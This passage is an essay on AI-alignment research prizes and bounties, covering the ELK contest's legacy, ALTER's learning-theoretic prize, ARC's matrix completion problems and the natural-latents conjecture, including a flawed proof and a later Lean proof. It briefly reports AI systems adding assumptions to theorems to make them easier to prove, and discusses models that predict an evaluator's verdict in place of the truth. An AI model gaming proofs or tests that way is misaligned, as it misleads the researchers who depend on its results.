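One recent training method resembles an idea from the contest. Several entrants had suggested training a model on the judgments of increasingly careful evaluators, labeled by how careful each evaluator was, and then asking for the judgment of an evaluator better than any in the training data. The Center's counterexample was that a model might learn how the labels were produced, and behave badly when given a label that the process could never have produced. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) likewise trains a language model on several standards of oversight, in the hope that it will respond to an ideal evaluator when people use it.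 The method could be useful even if the Center's objection is correct, because a worst-case counterexample doesn't show how often a method will fail.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem formally and proves a limit on what training can achieve. It calls an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is what the system considers most likely. A system that knows enough and reasons well enough will be truthful whenever it is honest, so developers might hope to teach honesty by rewarding correct answers.

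The theorem shows why this may fail. Suppose an engineer trains a model to say whether pieces of code contain bugs, and labels every training example correctly. Code outside the training set contains subtle bugs that the engineer would miss. A model that predicts the truth and a model that predicts the engineer's verdict both get perfect scores in training, and a training method that selects models only by performance may produce either. If the engineer instead mislabels some training examples in ways the model can learn to predict, every model that performs as well as possible predicts the engineer's verdict.

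Christiano and colleagues had made the same argument informally when they compared the direct translator with the human simulator. The proof shows that no amount of correct feedback on a model's behaviour can guarantee honesty under these conditions. It does not rule out methods that examine how a model reaches its answers, which the Center had advised entrants to look for in 2022. But Friedl and colleagues assumed that developers and AI systems describe the world with the same variables, so they left out ontology mismatch, the basis of all the counterexamples in the Center's contest rules.

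## Prizes for theorems within one research agenda, from 2022

The judges of the ELK prize had to find a counterexample to every proposal, but a sponsor who asks for theorems can leave more of the work to the entrants, who have to supply proofs. In September 2022, Vanessa Kosoy announced a $50,000 prize for the best substantial contribution to the learning-theoretic agenda, a research program that had won Kosoy $7,500 in the AI Alignment Prize four years earlier. The Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), an Israeli research and advocacy organisation, sponsored the prize. Entrants had until 1 October 2023.

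The agenda's goal is a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. As Kosoy (2023) explained in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, it starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives simpler ones a higher probability, updates on what it observes and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer can run AIXI. It does best only on average across those environments, and it is not guaranteed to do well in the one it is in.

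Kosoy wants a theory that could prove a particular AI design aligned under stated assumptions, much as cryptographers prove that a protocol is secure. A security proof offers no protection when its assumptions fail, for example when a user picks a password that is easy to guess. But with a proof of alignment, people would have to check only the assumptions rather than trust a long chain of informal arguments.

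ALTER listed eight eligible topics, half of which involved infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which an agent considers a set of probability distributions and plans for the worst one. One of the others was learning in environments with irreversible steps, or "traps".

### Learning when mistakes are permanent

Suppose an agent has a machine with two buttons, A and B, that locks after the first press. In one possible world, the agent loses a point every day forever if it presses A and gains a point every day forever if it presses B. In the other, the effects are reversed. The agent doesn't know which world it is in.

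Learning theorists often measure an agent by its regret, the reward it loses compared to an agent that knew the environment from the start. If the machine didn't lock, the agent could press A, see the result and switch if necessary, so it would never lose more than two points. With the lock, a wrong press loses the agent two points every day, or 2,000 points over 1,000 days. An agent that chooses by flipping a coin loses 1,000 points on average in either world. Theorists usually require average daily regret to shrink towards zero before they say that an agent has learned, and no algorithm can achieve this in both worlds.

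Much of the theory assumes that an agent can always get back to where it was, which avoids the difficulty. This is a poor assumption for AI safety, since an AI system that injures its user or corrupts the source of its own rewards may have no way to undo the damage. An agent could instead try to do as well as possible on average, given its initial beliefs. In the example, it would press whichever button was more likely to be the good one. But this calculation is NP-hard, even when there are only a few possible environments, each small and free of randomness. NP-hard means that nobody knows a fast method that always works.

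ALTER suggested two approaches. One was to consider only agents with a fixed, finite memory, for which the calculation might be easier. The other was to start from behaviour that people already know to be safe, which Kosoy calls the "expanding safety envelope". For example, a robot might be in a building with some rotten floors. It knows that the first two rooms are safe, and a plan on the wall of the second shows that the third is too. It can then enter the third room, where it may find evidence about a fourth. A theorem might guarantee that the robot eventually does as well as the best policy that uses only actions the robot could discover to be safe.

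Kosoy pointed out that an agent considering a rich range of environments can at best establish approximately that a new action is safe. The approach also does not help the agent with two buttons, which has no safe action to start from.

### One entry in a year

A winning entry had to contain either a new theorem that was difficult to prove or an unexpected new definition with "an array of natural properties". ALTER named existing results that would have met the standard. Kosoy would choose three finalists, and four judges (Kosoy, Alexander Appel, Adam Shimi and Daniel Filan) would score each one from 0 to 4. The winner needed at least 12 of the 16 possible points, so an entry that got a zero from one judge needed full marks from the other three.

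Any competent mathematician could check the proofs, but whether a theorem was difficult enough or a definition natural enough was a matter of opinion, so the prize was a judged award. Kosoy could have offered bounties on exact conjectures instead, but these are easy to get wrong, and ALTER would have had to pay anyone who refuted a badly stated one, even in a short comment. The 2023 overview of the agenda, for example, included a conjecture that, roughly, the behaviour of a sufficiently capable agent reveals its goals. A reader asked about changing the goals slightly in situations that the agent never reaches: a Go program's winning strategy should stay the same if some weird position is worth −1.01 points instead of −1. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture as stated was "obviously false" and suggested repairs.

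ALTER barred its employees, board members and anyone else it supported from entering, along with the judges and their partners and close relatives. These rules are ordinary, but in such a small field they probably excluded many of the people best able to win.

Kosoy ran the contest mainly to hire researchers. ALTER would consider a winner for a job but did not guarantee one. It promised no mentoring, partly because it wanted people who could work with little guidance, but Kosoy expected to comment on well-written proposals.

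According to a reply under ALTER's announcement, the prize received only one entry, which was not good enough to win. Entrants had more than a year, and one reader had praised ALTER for announcing the prize so early, so short notice can't have been the main reason for the weak response. Another reader had written that they were "far from good enough" to contribute.

People who might have been good enough first had to learn the theory, which was hard. In March 2023, halfway through the contest, John Wentworth, later a judge for AI Alignment Awards, offered $500 for an explanation of infra-Bayesianism in the language of game theory. Wentworth (2023) argued in *$500 Bounty/Contest* that an agent that plans for the worst case is playing a game against an adversary who picks the environment, and that the existing write-ups obscured this with unnecessarily abstract mathematics. Wentworth would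 divide the money by "highly-subjective judgement", and entered a three-paragraph sketch of the idea as a baseline, so that an entry had to add something to it to win.

Other readers added $980. One contributor then heard that infra-Bayesianism might not be very insightful and expected to be disappointed, but left the money in. In *Result of the bounty contest to explain infra-Bayes*, Wentworth reported that no entry had done exactly what the contest asked. David Matolcsi received $1,110, three-quarters of the pool, for an explanation without any mathematics, which Wentworth considered the best conceptual account so far. Readers who were pooling money for an introduction to infra-Bayesianism were not ready to prove new theorems in it. Kosoy wrote an overview of the whole agenda partly because earlier writing had left people confused about why the mathematics mattered. It came out in April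 2023, less than six months before the deadline.

### Two matrix problems

The Alignment Research Center chose problems that a mathematician could attempt without knowing anything about its agenda. In May 2023, it offered $5,000 for solving either of two problems about matrices (grids of numbers).

A covariance matrix records how several quantities vary together. Each diagonal entry is the variance of one quantity, and each other entry is the covariance of two. Such a matrix M is always positive semidefinite, meaning that vᵀMv is at least zero for every list of weights v, because vᵀMv is the variance of the weighted sum of the quantities and a variance can't be negative.

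Suppose four quantities each have a variance of 1. A and B have a correlation of 0.9, as do B and C, and C and D. A and D have a correlation of −0.9, and nobody has measured the other two pairs. These four correlations can't all be right, whatever the missing ones are, because the first three require A and D to have a correlation of at least 0.216. They also fail a quick test. The sum of the first three minus the fourth is 3.6, but in any positive semidefinite matrix with ones on the diagonal it is at most 2√2, or about 2.83.

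The Center's *Prizes for matrix completion problems* asked for fast ways to handle much larger cases:

| | What the solver receives | What the algorithm must do |
|---|---|---|
| First problem | m entries of an n-by-n symmetric matrix, including the diagonal | Decide whether any choice of the missing entries makes the matrix positive semidefinite |
| Second problem | A matrix A and a list of m positions in AAᵀ | Find a positive semidefinite matrix that agrees with AAᵀ in those positions |

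The second problem always has an answer, AAᵀ itself, but calculating all of it takes too long. In both problems, the algorithm had to finish in about nm steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. If n is 10,000 and m is 50,000, the limit is about 500 million steps, whereas multiplying out AAᵀ in the ordinary way takes about a trillion.

The Center would also pay for a proof that no such algorithm exists, provided the proof relied on a hardness assumption already in the literature. Contestants who came to doubt that a fast algorithm existed could therefore try to prove that none did, whereas contestants in Halac and colleagues' model give up.

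The problems arose from the Center's work on heuristic estimators, which estimate a quantity from incomplete arguments and revise the estimate when they receive more. The Center hoped to use them for quantities such as the variance of a neural network's output. If random inputs with equal variances and no correlations pass through a layer that only multiplies them by a matrix A, the variance of the sum of the outputs weighted by v is vᵀAAᵀv. An estimator with time to calculate only m entries of AAᵀ must in effect guess the rest. The Center wanted its estimates to be nonnegative for all weights, which requires guesses that make the whole matrix positive semidefinite.

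In the discussion of the Center's announcement, readers soon found a mistake in the statement of the first problem. The original version did not supply the whole diagonal, because the Center thought a solver could delete any row and column whose diagonal entry was missing. A reader gave a two-by-two counterexample with a missing entry and a 0 on the diagonal and 1s elsewhere. Deleting the row and column with the missing entry leaves only the 0, which is positive semidefinite, but no value for that entry makes the full matrix positive semidefinite. The Center changed the statement so that the solver always knows the diagonal.

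The hardest requirement was precision. The Center would accept a small error, ε, in deciding whether a matrix was positive semidefinite, but it wanted the running time to grow only with the logarithm of 1/ε. Each extra digit of accuracy would then add about the same amount of work, whereas it would multiply the work by ten if the time grew in proportion to 1/ε.

Jacob Stavrianos and Som Bagchi explained in a comment why this was difficult. Methods that only multiply a matrix by vectors can skip its zeros, but they gain accuracy slowly. Squaring the matrix repeatedly gains accuracy quickly, but it fills in the zeros, which makes it take too many steps. Their argument wasn't a proof, but the Center came to suspect that nobody could meet the original target for the first problem. It extended the contest from three months to the end of September and said it would also pay for an algorithm whose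 running time was proportional to nm/ε. It added that it did not expect new entries to win and didn't recommend starting one.

Christiano announced the results on 20 December 2023. Nobody had completely solved either problem, but three contributions won partial prizes of $500. Stavrianos and Bagchi shared one for their comment. Elad Hazan won another for solving a related problem and pointing out a relevant paper, and Shalev Ben-David won the third for showing how to reduce the question to calculating the gamma 2 norm.

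The Center's *Matrix completion prize results* (2023) mainly concludes that the problems are hard and probably have no simple solution that the Center overlooked. Christiano guessed that an algorithm with the weaker dependence on precision was possible, but expected even that to be challenging.

After 20 days, *Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems* (Angell, 2024) gave an algorithm for the first problem that needs about nm/ε steps, and a somewhat slower one for the second. The first algorithm looks for a weighted sum of the known entries that no positive semidefinite matrix could produce, like the sum of 3.6 in the example with four quantities. It improves the weights using only the largest eigenvalue of a mostly empty matrix and the corresponding eigenvector, which are quick to calculate. The running time matches the easier target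 that the Center had set during the contest, although the two define precision slightly differently. The original targets, which called for logarithmic dependence on precision, remained unmet.

By then the Center no longer needed the result it had asked for, because it had decided that a natural estimator probably wouldn't give non-negative estimates for every list of weights at once. It now required the estimate for a particular list to be non-negative only after the estimator had seen a proof for that list. A related theorem by Eric Neyman, a researcher at the Center, supported this view. It showed that a similar guarantee was incompatible with the Center's other requirements for a fast estimator, unless two classes of computational problem that most experts believe to be different are the same.

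The $1,500 was well spent if it helped the Center abandon an unrealistic goal. The contest may also have helped the Center find people to work with, since its blog later listed Stavrianos among the researchers, visitors and collaborators on one of its projects.

### Alice, Bob and the apple

In the same month as the matrix prize, Wentworth posted *$500 Bounty/Prize Problem*, which is about communication. In it, Alice picks a rule that turns a string of bits into a 0 or a 1. Bob sees the rule's output for several random strings, but only some of the bits in each string. The task is to find how often Alice should pick each rule so that Bob learns as much as possible about her choice.

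Wentworth wanted to understand concepts that different observers can share. A parent teaching a child the word "apple" is in Alice's position, and the child doesn't see everything the parent sees. The word is useful only if its meaning survives the loss of some information. The majority value of 101 bits usually stays the same when ten of them are lost, but whether the number of 1s is odd can't be determined if even one bit is missing.

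One reader solved the case in which Bob sees a very large number of examples. Alice should group the rules that Bob can't tell apart and make every group equally likely. Two-bit strings have 16 possible rules. If Bob sees one bit at a time, he can identify all of them except "the bits differ" and "the bits match", since under either rule the output looks like a coin flip. Alice should therefore pick each of the other 14 rules with probability 1/15, and each of these two with probability 1/30.

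Wentworth replied that the answer deserved at least some of the money. The terms allowed partial or full awards for variations on the problem, depending on how useful Wentworth thought they were. Readers also questioned the problem itself, which assumed that every string was equally likely. The world is not random, and almost no random image contains an apple, so a perfect solution might have revealed little about how people learn words. Wentworth's later bounty on natural latents asked for a proof or disproof of a single conjecture.

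### How to read an unclaimed bounty

An unclaimed bounty is evidence of a hard problem only if capable people tried to solve it. Suppose a sponsor thinks a problem is equally likely to be moderately hard, with a 40 percent chance that a capable person who tries will solve it, or very hard, with a 2 percent chance. If three capable people try independently and fail, the probability that the problem is very hard rises from 50 to 81 percent. If only one tries and fails, it rises to 62 percent, and if nobody tries, it stays at 50. Sponsors rarely know how many people tried, because most of those who fail don't tell the sponsor.

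The Center was in a better position than most to judge difficulty, since people discussed their attempts in public and sent in partial results. It still overestimated the difficulty of the weaker version of the first problem. Angell had recently developed the necessary optimisation method with a colleague, so the problem was probably much easier for Angell than for most people who had looked at it. A few dozen failures by people without that method were weak evidence of how hard Angell would find the problem.

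ALTER's prize was ten times larger than the Center's and drew only one entry, so the size of the prize can't be the whole explanation. ALTER's prize may still have been too small for the work involved. If learning the agenda and proving a hard theorem took $50,000 worth of time, as in the earlier worked example, only someone certain to win would break even, though the prospect of a job would help.

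The narrow audience seems to have mattered more. *Gauging interest for a learning-theoretic agenda mentorship* describes the typical applicant for a program on the same agenda as a doctoral student or postdoc in mathematics or computer science, and lists experience proving original theorems as a requirement. Most such people have never heard of the agenda, and many are already paid to work on something else. Kosoy has since written that the agenda still has more problems ready to work on than researchers. The prize's failure is therefore very weak evidence of how hard it is to prove a theorem about traps.

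Poor publicity can distort the evidence too. LessWrong's *Bounties & Prizes (active)* page still listed the matrix prize and Wentworth's channel problem in April 2025, long after both had closed. One reader understood that the matrix bounty was more or less over but still spent a couple of hours on the second matrix problem because the page listed it as active.

Even a theorem that earned 16 points out of 16 from the judges would not have shown that the agenda was worth pursuing. Kosoy argues that every fundamental question about intelligent agents matters for alignment, because if people don't understand some aspect of agency, an AI system without it is probably too weak to protect humanity and a system with it is probably misaligned. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to pay for a theorem about traps. Someone who thinks that engineers can make AI systems safe by testing them, without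 a general theory, would see the same theorem as good mathematics with little bearing on safety.

EA Forum's *Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience* records a $316,900 grant from Lightspeed Grants to ALTER for learning-theoretic AI. Nobody won the prize, which was less than a sixth of that amount.

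## A $500 bounty on a conjecture about natural latents, 2025 to 2026

On 21 April 2025, John Wentworth and David Lorell offered $500 for a proof of one conjecture that they had already stated. A valid proof should have been easier to recognise than a winning entry for ALTER, whose judges would have had to decide whether a theorem was difficult enough. Entrants needed some information theory but didn't have to learn the sponsors' wider research program. Four months later, the sponsors published a proof themselves and closed the bounty, but two other researchers found that the proof was wrong.

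### Natural latents

A latent variable is something a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly, such as the bias of a die. Two models can make the same predictions with completely different latent variables. This is a version of the ontology mismatch behind the counterexamples in the ELK contest. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) asks when one agent can guarantee that its latent variable is a function of another agent's. The paper assumes that both agents predict the same observations, and that each agent's latent variable fully explains how those observations are related.

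They answer that the variable has to be a natural latent, which means that a latent variable Λ satisfies two conditions relative to two observations, X₁ and X₂. The first, mediation, is that X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known. The second, redundancy, is that either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to work out Λ. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium satisfies both. A measurement in any one region gives the temperature, and someone who knows the temperature learns almost nothing about one region by studying another far away.

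To see why this answer holds, suppose Alice's latent variable satisfies both conditions, and Bob explains the same observations with a different one. Anyone can work out Alice's variable from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, so it consists of information that the two observations share. Bob's variable has to capture everything they share, so it determines Alice's. Redundancy is also necessary, because Bob might use X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, and Alice's has to be a function of whichever he picks.

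Real observations satisfy these conditions only approximately, and there are two ways to relax them. In the table, I(A;B∣C) is the number of bits that A reveals about B to someone who already knows C, H(A∣B) is the uncertainty about A, in bits, that remains after learning B, and ε is a small error.

| Condition | Stochastic natural latent | Deterministic natural latent |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | I(X₁;X₂∣Λ) ≤ ε | I(X₁;X₂∣Λ) ≤ ε |
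| Redundancy, from X₁ | I(Λ;X₂∣X₁) ≤ ε | H(Λ∣X₁) ≤ ε |
| Redundancy, from X₂ | I(Λ;X₁∣X₂) ≤ ε | H(Λ∣X₂) ≤ ε |

Either observation alone nearly determines the value of a deterministic natural latent Λ. A stochastic natural latent can remain uncertain after one observation, as long as the other would add little information about it. Every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one, but some stochastic natural latents are not deterministic.

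The sponsors' main example was a biased die. Suppose someone rolls it in two batches of 500, and about 20 percent of the rolls are sixes. The batches are independent given the bias, so mediation holds exactly. Either batch gives the chance of a six to within about 1.8 percentage points, and adding the other would only narrow that to about 1.3. The bias is therefore roughly a stochastic natural latent. It is not a deterministic one, because even a thousand rolls are too few to distinguish a 20.1 percent chance of a six from a 20.2 percent chance.

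### The conjecture and its terms

Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one with a similar error also exists. This is easy to prove when the error is zero. Suppose French and Finnish share no words, and someone picks one of the two languages at random, then picks two words from it independently. The language is a deterministic natural latent, since either word reveals it. The language plus an unrelated coin flip is a stochastic natural latent, because neither word reveals anything about the coin. Dropping the coin flip leaves the deterministic one.

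What to drop is less obvious with the die. One could round the chance of a six to the nearest 10 percentage points, and estimates from the two batches would then usually agree. But rounding weakens mediation, because if we know only that the chance lies between 15 and 25 percent, many sixes in the first batch are a reason to expect many in the second. Finer rounding improves mediation but worsens redundancy. The conjecture implies that, for this and every other pair of observations, some deterministic variable balances the two well.

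The sponsors wanted the theorem because deterministic natural latents are simpler to use. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* had already shown that any two of them for the same observations carry approximately the same information. But deterministic latents seemed less general. One of the sponsors worried that relying on them would mean "assuming our way out of reality", in a comment on *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem*, a related bounty from May 2025. If the conjecture was true, the sponsors could use the simpler definition without losing generality.

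A proof that guaranteed a deterministic natural latent with errors of at most 2ε or 3ε would win the $500. If the bound was much looser, the sponsors would decide whether it was good enough. The bound had to hold for large errors as well as small ones, and go to zero as ε did. A counterexample might earn part of the money, depending on how thoroughly it ruled out similar conjectures. Proofs needed to be only about as rigorous as the sponsors' own posts.

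These terms reduced the risk of paying for an answer that met the bounty's wording but not its intent. But someone with a proof of 10ε, or a counterexample to 3ε that left 4ε possible, would have had to submit it without knowing whether they would be paid.

The May bounty offered another $500 for a stronger result, which would also settle the first conjecture if its error bounds were good enough. The sponsors called a variable that satisfies the redundancy conditions a "redund". They wanted a proof that any two observations have a maximal redund, one that contains approximately all the information in every other redund and is approximately deterministic. If several people published important steps towards a proof, the sponsors might divide the money according to their contributions, so entrants had less reason to keep unfinished ideas secret.

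One reader found the problem attractive because it required a single, fairly precise theorem and little background, and probably fewer than ten people had worked on it. Another pointed out that it generalised an old problem in information theory, and sketched a counterexample using 100 independent pairs of coins, where the two coins in each pair agree 89 percent of the time. One person sees the first coin of every pair and another sees the second. A variable that copies the first coin of one pair is a redund with an error of half a bit, so there are 100 unrelated redunds with that error. A variable that copied all 100 first coins would have an error of 50 bits, far more than a small multiple of half a bit. The reader had not proved that no other variable could do better.

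Readers also worked on the original conjecture in public. Several tried to group values of Λ that gave similar predictions, a more general form of rounding. A sponsor told one of them that building the new variable directly from the observations wouldn't work, but later admitted this was wrong. Another reader tried Google's Gemini, which couldn't prove the conjecture.

### The sponsors' proof

On 22 August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell published *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, after spending most of the previous four months on the problem. They declared the bounty closed and reduced the total on offer in *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* to $500, explaining that they had claimed the other half themselves.

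The proof gave a deterministic natural latent with errors of at most 9ε, and it had two parts. The first part replaced Λ with a new variable, Λ′, by resampling. In the die example, this would mean looking only at the second batch of rolls and drawing a bias at random from those that the batch makes plausible. Since Λ′ depends only on X₂, it satisfies one redundancy condition exactly. A lemma in an earlier post, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, limited the error on the other condition to 9ε.

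The second part is to find variables that are at least as good as Λ′ and cannot be improved on one condition without getting worse on another. The sponsors argued that merging some of such a variable's values makes it deterministic without increasing any error. One reader illustrated this with a room whose temperature affects whether a mirror fogs up and whether people get goose pimples. Merging would leave two values, one for temperatures at which the mirror fogs and one for temperatures at which it doesn't. Another reader noted that the example works only if goose pimples appear at about the same temperature as the fog clears, or the reverse.

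Readers congratulated the sponsors. One had worried that the agenda was stuck and was now "very much excited". The sponsors expected to largely abandon stochastic natural latents, and within two weeks they had finished *Natural Latents*, which rewrote an older paper to use the simpler deterministic definition. They later added a note to the paper's forum version saying that the proof had a fatal flaw. The paper's theorems don't depend on the proof, but the sponsors could no longer be sure that the deterministic definition was general enough.

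### The step that failed

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood had planned to try for the bounty, but the sponsors published their proof just before the two started. Gillen and Harwood decided instead to study the proof and try to improve on the factor of 9, as a project with Dovetail, an agent foundations research group. After about 20 hours, they found a mistake in the resampling lemma.

The lemma measured errors with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution predicts outcomes that really come from another. KL divergence is awkward because it doesn't behave like a distance. Going from A to B and then from B to C can cost much less than going straight from A to C. The sponsors tried to get around this in three steps:

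1. They replaced Λ with a variable that equals Λ with a small probability p and is otherwise a constant. This multiplies every error by p, so a proof for tiny errors would cover errors of any size.
2. They argued that when errors are tiny, KL divergence is almost exactly twice the square of the Hellinger distance, which does behave like an ordinary distance.
3. They linked the two distributions they cared about by a path with three stages, each no longer than √(ε/2). The whole path is then at most 3√(ε/2) long, and doubling the square of that gives 9ε.

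The second step is wrong. The approximation is good when the ratio of each outcome's probabilities under the two distributions is close to 1. The first step makes the probabilities smaller but leaves their ratios unchanged. Suppose an outcome has a probability of 1 in 1,000 under one distribution and 1 in 100,000 under the other. The KL divergence is about 0.0036, while the approximation gives 0.0016. Making the outcome a thousand times rarer under both distributions divides both figures by about a thousand, so the approximation is still too low by a factor of 2.2. If the ratio were 10,000 instead of 100, it would be too low by a factor of 4.2, and this factor grows without limit as the ratio increases.

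The lemma itself is also false, as a simple example shows. Suppose there are two alarms. The second rings on one night in a trillion, and the first rings on half of those nights and never on any others. Let Λ be whether the first alarm rings. The only error arises when someone hears the second alarm and can't tell whether the first one rang, and this error averages one trillionth of a bit.

Resampling Λ from the second alarm gives a new variable, Λ′. On the rare nights when that alarm rings, a coin flip determines Λ′, so it is sometimes "yes" even though the first alarm was silent. Someone who knew only that the first alarm was silent would give a "yes" a probability of one in four trillion, and KL divergence heavily penalizes outcomes considered so unlikely. The new error is more than ten times the old one, and the ratio grows without limit as the alarms get rarer. The lemma assumed that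 no combination of events was impossible, but giving the impossible ones a vastly smaller probability hardly changes the result. This example doesn't refute the conjecture, because the original Λ was already a deterministic natural latent.

Gillen and Harwood had found the flaw through a similar but more complicated case. While they were testing the lemma on a computer, one example gave a ratio above 10. Almost all of its probability was on one outcome, and such extreme numbers often cause rounding errors. One of them, convinced this was a rounding error, spent a full day trying to trace it. Recalculating with SymPy, a program for exact mathematics, confirmed the example, although SymPy turned out to have a bug that occasionally lost precision.

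They reported the mistake in a comment on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* in October 2025, about eight weeks after the sponsors closed the bounty. The sponsors replied that they had seen similar counterexamples and assumed these were numerical errors. At first they thought the flaw might be fixable, but after checking the code and the mathematics, they were more than 80 percent sure it was fatal to "a pretty big chunk of our theory".

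By the end of the month, Lorell had proved a version of the lemma using a different measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. No outcome can be more than twice as likely under either distribution as under the average, so extreme ratios matter much less. In this version, resampling produces errors of at most five times the sum of the original three. But the sponsors had used KL divergence in nearly all their previous work, and they weren't sure they should change everything to suit one lemma. The original conjecture was open again, and they added "Nope, nevermind" to the notice that had closed the bounty.

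### How large the constant has to be

Gillen and Harwood kept working on the conjecture part-time. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (Gillen and Harwood, 2026) contains no proof but a good deal of evidence that the conjecture is true. For many pairs of observations, they added up the three errors of the best stochastic latent and compared the total with that of the best deterministic latent. When each observation had two possible values, they never found a deterministic total more than about 1.82 times the stochastic total. With three possible values, the largest reliable ratios were around 1.79.

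A pair of fair coins that agree 89 percent of the time gives a ratio of 1.82. The table shows the errors in bits:

| Latent variable | Mediation error | Redundancy errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant, which carries no information | 0.50 | 0 and 0 | 0.50 |
| A copy of the first coin | 0 | 0 and 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Whether both coins are heads | 0.01 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.51 |
| A noisy record: the shared result with 95 percent reliability if the coins agree, or a random result if they differ | 0.07 | 0.10 and 0.10 | 0.275 |

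The first three are deterministic, and the noisy record is stochastic. The noisy record does well because it has enough information to explain most of the agreement between the coins but little that is specific to either one. If the coins agreed more often, copying one of them would work better, and if they agreed less often, there would be little agreement to explain.

The constant and the copies can be used with any pair of observations, so the best deterministic total is at most the smallest of I(X₁;X₂), H(X₁∣X₂) and H(X₂∣X₁). Gillen and Harwood hoped to finish the proof by showing that stochastic latents can't do much better than this, but a reader explained why that wouldn't work in general. Suppose the observations are two strings of random bits with identical first halves and unrelated second halves. The shared half is a natural latent with no error, yet each of the three quantities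 equals half the length of a string.

Gillen and Harwood came close to a proof for fair coins but had no good leads on the general case. They suggested that an automated theorem prover might solve it within a year or two.

### A proof checked by computer

Lorell announced a proof seven months later, on 11 August 2026, after about a month of experiments with language models. The models wrote it in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. According to the theorem, any two observations with finitely many values have a deterministic latent whose total error is at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. Lorell did not write the proof out in ordinary mathematical prose.

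Lean verifies every step of a proof, so nobody has to look for a mistake like the one in the resampling lemma. The sponsor still has to confirm that the theorem in the file is the one they wanted. Before Lorell's announcement, one researcher had independently written the conjecture in Lean without AI. They connected Lorell's proof to their own statement with a small amount of extra code and ran the result through a checker designed to catch proofs that exploit loopholes. It passed, so they didn't have to trust anything an AI system had written.

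Such precautions are worthwhile, because the same researcher had seen AI systems add assumptions to a theorem to make it easier to prove. Another contributor used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to extend the result to more than two observations, then checked the definitions and announced that they were correct as far as they could tell. They later noticed that the proof covered only a weaker kind of natural latent, which can be recovered when any one observation is left out. They had meant the kind that can be recovered from a single observation, and they eventually proved that version too. A third person had spent two weeks trying to get a proof from Anthropic's Claude Fable and another week trying to formalize it in Lean. They gave up after the model had found and fixed dozens of flaws, because they couldn't tell how much of the work was real.

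Contributors quickly lowered the constant in Lorell's result from 1,771 to 698 and then to 96, and one of them was optimistic about reaching single digits soon. Others worked on how low it could go. Lorell's tests had suggested a limit of about 1.84, close to Gillen and Harwood's figure, but a Lean proof showed that the best constant is at least 1.948. The earlier searches had therefore correctly suggested that the conjecture was true but had underestimated the constant, probably because they covered only small cases.

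The result also differs slightly from what the bounty asked for, because the theorem limits the total of the errors rather than each error separately. If each of the three stochastic errors is at most ε, their total is at most 3ε, so a constant of 1,771 guarantees only that each deterministic error is at most 5,313ε. Even a constant of 96 guarantees only 288ε. The sponsors had said that 2ε or 3ε would be fine and that they would decide about anything much larger, so they would have had to decide whether to accept the 1,771 proof if an outsider had submitted it.

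One contributor wanted a stronger theorem, in which the deterministic latent's mediation error would be no larger than the stochastic one's and only the redundancy errors could grow. Another reader's copy of Claude found a counterexample. It uses the coins that agree 89 percent of the time and a latent variable that reveals the first coin 1 percent of the time and is otherwise blank. This latent has a mediation error of 0.495 bits, and its redundancy errors total 0.005. A constant latent has a mediation error of 0.5, just above the 0.495 allowed. Every other deterministic latent has redundancy errors totaling at least 0.5, which is 100 times as much as the stochastic latent's. Making the variable blank more often increases this ratio without limit. The contributor agreed that this version was false and began looking at a weaker one.

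### Who paid for the checking

Neither sponsor has announced that anyone received the $500. One of the sponsors eventually proved the conjecture. Gillen and Harwood found the flaw in the first proof, but the bounty offered nothing for this because their counterexample refuted a lemma and the terms mentioned only counterexamples to the conjecture itself. Without their work, the sponsors might have relied on a false proof for much longer.

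The prize was also small for the amount of work involved. Gillen and Harwood spent about 20 hours finding the flaw and several more days verifying it. If that added up to 60 hours, the entire $500 would have paid them about $8 an hour. A grant from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, paid for Harwood's share. The grant let Harwood move from improving a bound to refuting a proof and then trying to find a new proof, while a bounty for a better bound would have paid nothing for this work.

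If an outsider had submitted the August 2025 proof, the sponsors would presumably have paid for it, since they believed it themselves. They knew the problem as well as anyone and had seen examples that contradicted the lemma. The judge in the earlier worked example accepted a few wrong answers from other people. Here the judges had written the proof themselves and had just spent four months hoping for this result, so they were poorly placed to doubt it. A sponsor could reduce the risk by publishing a proof and waiting a few months before paying. Eight weeks would have been enough in this case, but only because two people wanted to study the proof closely. Requiring a Lean proof is safer, and much more practical now that language models can write one.

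A sponsor can't use Lean to judge whether the theorem was worth having. In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell expected it to be "foundational for basically all of our work on natural latents going forward". A year later, someone working to extend the Lean proof said they didn't think it was particularly important to the wider agenda compared to many other questions. They had spent a lot of compute on it but little of their own time, and had mostly enjoyed the challenge. The sponsors are better placed to know what their own research needs, although their main paper did not rely on the theorem.

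The proof has also done little so far to explain why the conjecture is true. One contributor expected a proof with a nearly optimal constant to reveal much more about the structure of the problem than one with a loose constant. Another promised to spend as long as it took to understand such a proof if anyone found it. A reader asked Lorell why such a simple statement had no simple proof, and suggested that the proof might be short in some missing theory, or that the conjecture might be an unnatural question. Lorell had no idea, but hoped a simpler proof would help answer this.

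## A scored contest for estimating neural network outputs, 2026

On 28 May 2026, the Alignment Research Center opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge. Contestants write a program that receives the weights of a neural network and predicts the network's average output within a fixed computing budget. A grader then compares the prediction to a very accurate reference figure. Every attempt gets a numerical score, whereas Lean can check a finished proof but can't measure how close an unfinished one has come.

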